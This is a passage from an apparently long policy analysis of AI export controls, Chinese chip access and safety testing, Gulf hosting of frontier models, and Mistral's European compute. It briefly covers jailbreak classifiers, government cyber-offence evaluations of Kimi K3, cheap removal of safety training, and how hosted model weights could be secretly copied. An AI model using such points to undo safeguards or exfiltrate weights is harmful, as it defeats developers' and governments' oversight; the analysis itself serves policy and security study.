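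Before the order was withdrawn, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside compute for government research. Lutnick said his department had reassessed the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) does not identify which change persuaded him.

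### Whether the order made the models safer

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through this safety margin before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got through only to requests within this margin. If so, closing that gap with the new classifier made the margin a little harder to enter but stopped few real attacks.

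According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI's finding undermines the order, because the government had found the old safeguards inadequate.

Without the order, Anthropic would probably not have tightened Fable 5 so quickly, because it considered the behaviour low-risk and the new classifier annoys paying customers. But the order also did some harm to security elsewhere. American institutions that used Mythos 5 to repair their systems went two weeks without it, and foreign ones waited longer. Rozenshtein also warned that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

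In the longer term, a developer that has seen a competitor's warnings and a partner's test report lead to a shutdown may also publish fewer warnings and let fewer outsiders test its models. There is no evidence of this yet, and Anthropic did the opposite by opening a programme for security researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks.

The greater benefit may come from earlier government testing, which could catch a serious flaw before a model reaches the public. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, a threat that makes the system close to mandatory. Taking part gives developers little certainty, because government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch and the government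 still ordered it offline.

Export control is also a clumsy safety tool because it restricts a model according to who receives it. Under the June order, Anthropic's American employees could have kept using Mythos 5 inside the company, however dangerous it was. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that rules on public release don't cover developers' internal work, which is where the failure behind OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face occurred.

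### Moving abroad with American staff, chips or weights

A developer that moves its legal seat out of the United States can still be subject to such orders. Suppose one moves its seat to London but keeps its researchers in San Francisco and its weights in a data centre in Virginia. The London parent is now a "foreign person", so if BIS sends it and its American subsidiary a letter like Anthropic's, the subsidiary needs a licence to send the weights to the parent.

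Copying the weights to London beforehand would help only partly. The June order covered transfers of the models between foreign countries and even within one, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). American law can therefore still apply to American-made weights after they leave the US. The British company could probably keep running the copy on its own machines, but under the US government's reading of the law, it would need a licence to let a customer in Paris use it. The courts might reject that reading, but they are much less likely to reject control of the weights themselves. The government therefore has a stronger legal case against a developer that is moving its models than against one that is serving customers.

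Having staff or machines in the United States can also bring a foreign company under US export rules. If the London company stores a new model on American servers, sending it back out of the country is an export. If its San Francisco office gives the weights to a Canadian researcher there, that is a deemed export. American chips in a British data centre matter less under present rules. But the rescinded rule of January 2025 would have covered some weights trained abroad on such chips, and a future government could bring it back.

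A developer could escape an order like the one in June most fully by training a new model abroad, with staff and machines outside the United States, and never bringing the weights in. This is possible in principle but extremely expensive. Anthropic, for example, would still owe Amazon its minimum payments until 2036. The developer would also have to leave before a dispute began, since moving a frontier laboratory takes many months and BIS can send a letter the day it hears of the plan. Once the letter has arrived, taking an existing model abroad without permission is a crime, and the only lawful ways out of the order are a licence, a court ruling or an agreement with the government.

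## Chinese developers between US chip controls and Beijing's rules

The US export order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, but Chinese developers have faced US export controls on chips since October 2022. Since 2025, the Chinese government has also stopped them from buying some chips that the US would allow them to have. These restrictions have left them short of compute. The shortage may have made some of them more willing to publish their models' weights, but there is little evidence that it explains their weak record on safety testing.

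### How the US controls work

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send China chips that exceed certain limits.

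| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Requires licences to send China the best AI chips and the machines for making them |
| October 2023 | US | Extends the controls to slower versions that Nvidia had designed for China |
| Mid-2025 | US | Blocks the weaker H20 chip, then allows it |
| About August 2025 | China | Effectively halts purchases of the H20 |
| January 2026 | US | Offers case-by-case licences for the H200 |
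| January 2026 | China | Tells customs agents that the H200 may not enter |
| November 2026 | US | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The 2022 rule also set a limit based on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip of the time but had slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to such chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking machines. The controls therefore also limit how many AI chips Huawei can make to replace Nvidia's.

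Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences for the H200. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. That limit still excludes Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

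A Chinese company could avoid these limits by renting chips in another country. Under BIS's older opinions on cloud software, remote use isn't an export, so its rule of 16 November 2026 controls the chips instead of the rental. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers chips already in place if a data centre later starts providing such access. Data centres that already provided it have 90 days to get a licence.

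Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP each. A Chinese developer would now need a data centre with an American licence to repeat even that run in Malaysia.

This route had become important. TechCrunch, as relayed in UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, reported that leading Chinese laboratories had found access outside China to Grace Blackwell systems, which US firms may not export to them. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. One provider, Megaspeed of Singapore, serves Chinese companies from Malaysia and other countries, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV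 Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

Smuggling is another way around the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $27,000 a chip, that is roughly 6,000 chips, three times as many as in the cluster that trained V3.

### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

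Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic designers. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) reports that officials called in technology companies in January and told them not to buy the H200 unless strictly necessary. One source described this as "basically a ban for now". The companies had ordered more than two million of the chips when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

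Chinese officials gave no reason. Observers cited in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) suggest the motives were support for domestic chipmakers, security concerns and bargaining with Washington. By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. That month Chinese customs also banned an Nvidia gaming chip that AI developers had been buying as a substitute, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, which cites the Financial Times.

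Beijing later let some H200s in. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China and did not explain why. For most of 2026, Chinese developers that couldn't get H200s were blocked by Beijing, though US controls kept them from getting Blackwell chips.

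China accepts less compute now to depend less on the United States later, the kind of response Hirschman came to expect from the weaker side of a trading relationship. Chinese developers bear much of the burden, and they have less say in the decision than Nvidia had in Washington, where its chief executive lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200.

### What DeepSeek trained its models on

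In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese authorities encouraged it to use them. The chips were unstable, the connections between them were slow, and their software was worse than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend for running the model, and had to delay the release.

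Training a model on unfamiliar chips is harder than running a finished one, because a fault in one chip can halt the whole training run, while a failed request can be retried. But Ascend's software has gaps even for running models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) notes that the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, is a separate codebase that only partly matches the Nvidia version's features.

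DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and accounts differ on which chips it used to train the model. Huawei said DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Two months earlier, an unnamed US official had said that DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). The official did not say how the government knew. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them. Both accounts could be right, since a developer can use different chips for different stages of training.

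*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, shows how the company adapts to slow links between chips. V4's many specialised parts run on different chips and constantly exchange data. DeepSeek's software sends the data for one group of parts while the chips calculate for another. As a result, in the larger version of V4, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second needs a link of only about 163 gigabytes a second to avoid waiting. DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it made ordinary use 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. The company estimates that V4 is about three to six months behind the best American models.

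Since then Huawei has moved further into training. In June a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained V4 on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an already trained model's behaviour and takes much less compute than the main training run. Feng wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

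DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main hardware. Shan and Patel argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek and Huawei need each other, because DeepSeek can't buy enough compute and Huawei has no frontier laboratory to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

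If the plan works, an American chip rule could no longer stop DeepSeek directly, though it could still limit Huawei's production. But DeepSeek and its main supplier would then both be subject to the Chinese government, which could press either company to let a training run go ahead or to stop it.

### Moonshot and the joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, trained its Kimi K2 model on Nvidia H800s, according to the model's 2025 technical report. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that a later version, K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

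Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills on 23 July, based mainly on two tests (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a human expert would need around 20 hours to take over. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes.

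| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws through which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

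The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the table compares skills rather than the products customers get. They left K3's safeguards on, but it still attempted attacks. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. If K3 succeeds in one of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders and the testers had deliberately left a way in.

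Moonshot then published K3's weights, as TechInformed reports, so it can no longer withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. Better safeguards would have helped only a little. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Neither government stopped Moonshot from waiting, and nothing suggests that the company wanted to wait. It left users to contain the risk that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns of this risk in its release notes and advises users to set explicit limits.

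### What Chinese law requires before release

China regulates what models say to the public in great detail. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical document, the Basic Security Requirements, sets out the tests. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions from a separate list of forbidden questions. Other rules require the company to filter its training data.

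The listed risks include subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. The assessment doesn't require a company to find out whether its model can break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally. Because the measures regulate services, they probably don't cover weights that a company only posts for download.

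China's rules on catastrophic risks are much looser. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites law professor Zhang Linghan as saying that Chinese frontier regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on quick reports to the government. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new duties, according to AI Safety in China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that China was extending its national emergency system to AI but was still working out how to prevent AI emergencies and warn of them.

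A lack of administrative capacity can't explain this gap. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that Chinese regulators already enforce content rules far more burdensome than American or European rules on catastrophic risk. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at China's main AI conference, also describes regulators as focused on content.

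Version 2.0 of the Chinese government's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, discusses catastrophic risks and published model weights at greater length than the first version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Chinese companies' own commitments have produced little. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Several Chinese companies also signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which include publishing a safety framework. AI Frontiers found that none of them had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it calls compliance patchy worldwide.

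The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. The laboratory also tests models for frontier risks and published an updated analysis in February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). This shows that a Chinese institution can do such work, but the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

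### Whether scarce compute crowds out safety testing

The best evidence that US chip controls reduce safety testing in China comes from the conference conversations described in Asia Society's report. Several people argued that the controls leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. But many attendees wanted the controls lifted and named them as one of their main grievances. The report also says that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as legal compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Laboratories with that attitude might not test much more if they had more chips.

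Tests before release also take little computation compared with training. Ten attempts at the joint assessment's simulated network take at most one billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 on 33 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model. Ten attempts with V4 would need about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of its main training run, and a hundred tests of that size would need about 0.1%. This estimate leaves out testers' salaries and the extra computation needed for long texts, but even several times as much computation would hardly delay a model.

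DeepSeek published safety tests of its earlier R1 model in 2025, so it knows how to run them. The V4 report has sections on architecture, training and benchmarks, but none on safety.

Companies with plenty of compute can also get poor safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, France's Mistral and xAI, although xAI had computing capacity to spare. Anthropic, which is short of compute, got the highest grade. The index grades governance and transparency as well as testing, and a few companies can't settle whether compute shortages lead to lower grades.

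Scarcity is more likely to crowd out monitoring of models in use, which takes compute for as long as customers use them. If a developer already can't serve all its customers, monitoring on OpenAI's scale would take a significant amount of compute away from serving them. A refused request for compute, like those that members of OpenAI's superalignment team described, would be direct evidence that scarcity was crowding out safety work. No such account from a Chinese developer is known.

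### Whether scarcity encourages developers to publish weights

A developer with few chips can't serve many customers, but if it publishes its model's weights, cloud companies and other users supply the chips. The developer loses some revenue but gains users and a reputation. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so a user would need at least ten H200s just to hold them. Cloud companies and large organisations therefore supply most of the compute for such a model.

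DeepSeek's situation in April 2026 fits this account. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*, the company published V4's weights while warning that it could serve only a limited number of requests until Huawei delivered Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year. But this doesn't show that DeepSeek would have withheld the weights if it had more chips. It has published weights since 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that doing so attracted talented staff and was more a matter of culture than of business.

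Publishing model weights also helps Chinese developers commercially. The Straits Times notes that many governments have banned officials from using DeepSeek because of data privacy concerns, but a foreign company can run the published model on its own machines without sending data to China. A challenger may also publish weights simply to weaken competitors that sell access, even if it has enough compute. Meta had plenty when it pioneered the practice with its Llama models.

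Chip scarcity does not easily explain why Moonshot began publishing the weights of its main Kimi models in July 2025. The company had kept them secret until then, although the chip controls had applied throughout its life. Competition explains the timing better, because the change came half a year after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model had won users around the world and overshadowed Kimi in China.

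The Carnegie Endowment describes the Chinese government as generally supportive of published models. That support makes publication politically safe and perhaps attractive, but it isn't an order, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

Chip scarcity was therefore probably a supporting reason for DeepSeek to publish its weights, and a weaker one for Moonshot. If it were the main reason, DeepSeek should become less willing to publish weights as Huawei delivers more chips, and V5 will be an early test of this.

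## Hosting frontier models in the Gulf

The US government keeps the best American chips from China, but it has cleared large shipments to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and, more cautiously, to Saudi Arabia. Both countries offer American developers land, cheap power and investment. A developer that accepts runs its models on machines that another state can physically access. American chip rules give the host good reason not to seize a model openly, but they do much less to prevent secret copying. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not signed a lease for its planned site in Abu Dhabi, so it could still back out at little cost.

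### Stargate UAE and Humain

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and UAE investment in American data centres in return. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* reports that the Abu Dhabi company G42 pays for the site and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. OpenAI would therefore be the tenant of a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

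Stargate UAE is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and reports often confuse the two. The AI minister's estimate of more than $30 billion is for the whole 5 gigawatts, according to Cabral (2026) in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. That can hardly include the chips, since the Wall Street Journal puts servers and infrastructure at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. The National (2025) reported that the head of the state investor Mubadala had promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. In October, that capacity was "almost finished", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

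Humain is Saudi Arabia's state AI company. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund has owned 51% of it since 1 November 2026, and the oil company Aramco owns the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain aims to have 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

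Humain's expanded agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, which is about a twentieth of the 1.7-gigawatt target. The first 14 megawatts are due in late 2026 and the rest from mid-2027, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) describes some capacity that already runs on AMD and Cisco equipment. The frontier developer xAI announced in November 2025 that it would build a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

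### What the American permissions require

In 2025 the US let G42 and Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 needed as much power as Humain allots to similar chips, 35,000 would use about 80 megawatts, less than half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

The US has since treated the two countries differently. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, has let three groups in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence since 10 July: government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply for approval or rent from a company that is.

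G42 and Core42 will lose this permission on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS decides otherwise. The rule doesn't define "U.S. company". The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the two firms, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence, which the US government can revoke for a particular product or user. Park links the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties with the US and to the American export control officer stationed there.

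The UAE exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) add in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the general bans on certain users and uses still apply. The November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also still applies.

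All these conditions concern who gets the chips and who uses them. The July rule sets no standard for guarding a model's weights and doesn't limit who may enter the building. The 2025 licences may go further, but the government hasn't published them.

### What the host state could do

A host state's police can enter a data centre, and its guards and technicians may work for a company close to the state. Newer Nvidia chips can encrypt the data they work on and prove to a distant developer which software they are running. This helps against a technician who tries to snoop, but in October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a home-made device costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from servers with this kind of protection. A security service with months of access to the machines could presumably mount a more effective attack.

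Limits on outgoing traffic are another defence. Copying a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 1,400 gigabytes, takes less than 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit link but 13 days at 10 megabits a second, long enough that a developer could notice. These limits do not stop somebody from carrying the model out of the building on a storage drive.

The host country can also use the law to demand data. A court in Abu Dhabi could order OpenAI's local staff to hand over the requests customers send to its models, even if American law forbade the company to comply. The staff would then risk punishment in one country or the other. OpenAI could reduce this risk by keeping logs and encryption keys outside the UAE.

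A treaty would better protect a frontier model hosted in the Gulf. Under a treaty with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a data centre there that local officials can't enter without Estonian consent. Jesse Marks, an adviser on the region, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a country to host sensitive work it isn't allowed to inspect. No such treaty is known to cover Stargate UAE.

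A host government influences which uses a developer permits mainly by being a customer. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi that include public-sector work. If a ministry wanted to use a model to track dissidents and OpenAI refused, the government could cancel its contracts, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Unlike the Pentagon, it could also interfere with the data center that hosts the model.

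Electricity would be the government's obvious means of pressure. At full size the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), and state-controlled companies run Abu Dhabi's grid. Switching off a working data centre would idle G42's own investment and frighten every other tenant. Delaying a permit or grid connection for the next phase would do the government less harm and be much easier to deny. Williamson's theory of hold-up also predicts pressure when a customer asks for more capacity.

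### Running a model abroad or training it there

How much a developer exposes depends on what it does at the site.

| | Running a finished model | Training a new model |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the machines | One version of the weights, customers' requests and the answers | Successive versions of the weights, training software, data and research methods |
| Safety testing | The developer can finish it first | Much of it is still to come |
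| If the power fails | Requests go to other sites, if these have room | The run stops and later resumes from the last saved copy |
| If the developer leaves | It deletes the weights and redirects requests | It finishes the run first or moves it to another large cluster |

A developer that only runs models abroad can also choose which ones to send. It could keep its most capable model in the United States and free machines for it there by serving an older one from Abu Dhabi, though customer requests routed through Abu Dhabi would still be exposed. Training in the Gulf is much riskier than running models there, because a thief who copied a training run could get a model that its developer had not yet made safe, along with much of the knowledge needed to build the next one. The July rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

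### Whether Washington keeps control

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that American companies will operate the machines and that Washington can cut off the chip supply. Gulf states need new chips every few years, and no other country can sell them equally good ones. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and America's big cloud companies. G42 gave up its Huawei holdings, which suggests American conditions can change what a Gulf company does. The UAE also has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, which it would put at risk by seizing an American model.

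Critics worry most about theft, surveillance and the host's growing leverage. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the UAE government used ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, to spy on its users, but the app's makers denied this. Critics also doubt that the US government will enforce its own conditions. An Abu Dhabi investment vehicle bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, for $500 million, and Democrats in Congress have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals.

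The supporters are probably right about open seizure, since the UAE would lose its chip supply and gain a model that might be outdated within a year. But a threat to cut off chips deters theft only if someone is likely to discover the theft, and a security service that copied the weights could keep using them secretly. No theft from a Gulf data centre is publicly known, but a successful one might never come to light. Security inside the data centre therefore matters more than the export rules for preventing covert theft.

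### Anthropic's memo on Gulf money

Gulf states can also gain influence by investing in a developer. Anthropic turned down Saudi investors in 2024, citing national security. But an Emirati state fund became a shareholder that year by buying Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX.

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told employees in a Slack message obtained by Wired that Anthropic would now seek investment from the Gulf. He wrote that the region had "easily $100B or more" in capital and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it (quoted in Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He thought it difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.

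Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial" and still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East. But he saw that investors would gain "soft power" if Anthropic hoped to raise money from them again. He also worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without further concessions.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's AI fund MGX co-led its $30 billion round in February 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that Anthropic's October S-1 names no Gulf shareholder because none owns the 5% that would require disclosure. At a valuation of $2 trillion, even a stake just under 5% would be worth almost $100 billion. The S-1 mentions the Gulf only in a note on where securities can be marketed, which suggests that Anthropic has no large data centre there.

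The memo is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for his staff before the money arrived. It shows Anthropic giving up a principle to stay competitive, though the principle concerned who profits from AI rather than how safely Anthropic builds it. He thought refusing would hurt Anthropic but didn't claim it was impossible, and the quoted passages include no estimate of how much the company could have raised elsewhere. He blamed competitors for starting a "race to the bottom". Anthropic has since raised tens of billions of dollars on the stock market, so it could now turn down a Gulf investor more easily. No Gulf investor is known to have asked Anthropic to change a safety policy.

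### Iranian strikes on data centres

After American and Israeli attacks on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The resulting outages affected banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reports.

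Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones (AZs), so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region, or to data held only in one of its three UAE zones. It said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel (*Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. Most customers in Bahrain had already moved to other regions on Amazon's advice.

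If an attack destroyed a data center in the Gulf, a frontier developer would lose the machines and, with chips scarce, might wait months for replacements. It would still have the model, since it can keep copies of the weights in other countries. Backup sites in the same country help less in a war than after a fire, because an attacker can hit several of them.

Stargate UAE is an obvious target for Iran. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that in April Iran's armed forces named the site in a video, with a map showing it beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon's data centre in Bahrain because it supported American military intelligence, and they could give the same reason for attacking OpenAI, which also works for the Pentagon. There is no report of a strike on Stargate UAE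 itself, and an executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that construction never stopped.

Stan, citing Reuters, reports that the UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some perhaps underground. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved this plan. Spreading out the data centres would make them harder to destroy but less suitable for training.

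### How hard it would be to leave

Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that OpenAI was expected to take about 20% of the 5-gigawatt campus but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. Unless OpenAI has made other commitments privately, it is free not to move in. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts represent about $10 billion of equipment, a small amount compared with the $750 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute.

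Once OpenAI was running models in the Gulf, it could withdraw by deleting the weights within hours, but it would need free machines elsewhere to serve the affected customers. If its lease had a take-or-pay clause, it would also owe years of rent. The machines would probably stay behind, since G42 is paying for the project. The US government could block new chips and perhaps software updates, but the installed chips would keep working, and G42 could use them to run Emirati models or any model with published weights.

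Investment from the region could make it even harder for OpenAI to leave. Lee writes that funds there are reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, OpenAI could have a landlord, a large customer and a shareholder that all answer to the same government. It could still leave after a dispute, such as one over surveillance, but it might lose the customer and future investment as well as the site.

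Leaving Abu Dhabi also can't undo a theft of model weights, because a government that had copied them would still have them. OpenAI's most important safety decision about Abu Dhabi is therefore which models to send there.

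## Mistral and the attempt to build a European supply of compute

The French developer Mistral is trying to depend less on American companies, whereas the Gulf states accept American conditions in return for chips. In 2026 Mistral trained its largest model in European data centres that it runs itself. It still needs Nvidia's chips and has a tiny fraction of the compute of the largest US developers. The US government could therefore stop Mistral from growing, but it would struggle to take Mistral's models offline within hours, which it did to two of Anthropic's models in June. European law also limits developers by requiring them to do safety work, and it applies both to Mistral and to American companies that sell in Europe.

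### Which parts of Mistral's supply are European

In February 2024 Microsoft agreed to let Mistral train and run its next models in Microsoft's data centres, according to Newsio (2024). Mistral began buying equipment for its own cloud in April 2025 and put the first machines into regular service in February 2026, according to Mistral's *AI Cloud*. Its supply now looks like this:

| Layer | From the EU | From outside the EU |
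|---|---|---|
| Site | Data centres in France and Sweden | |
| Power | French and Swedish grids | |
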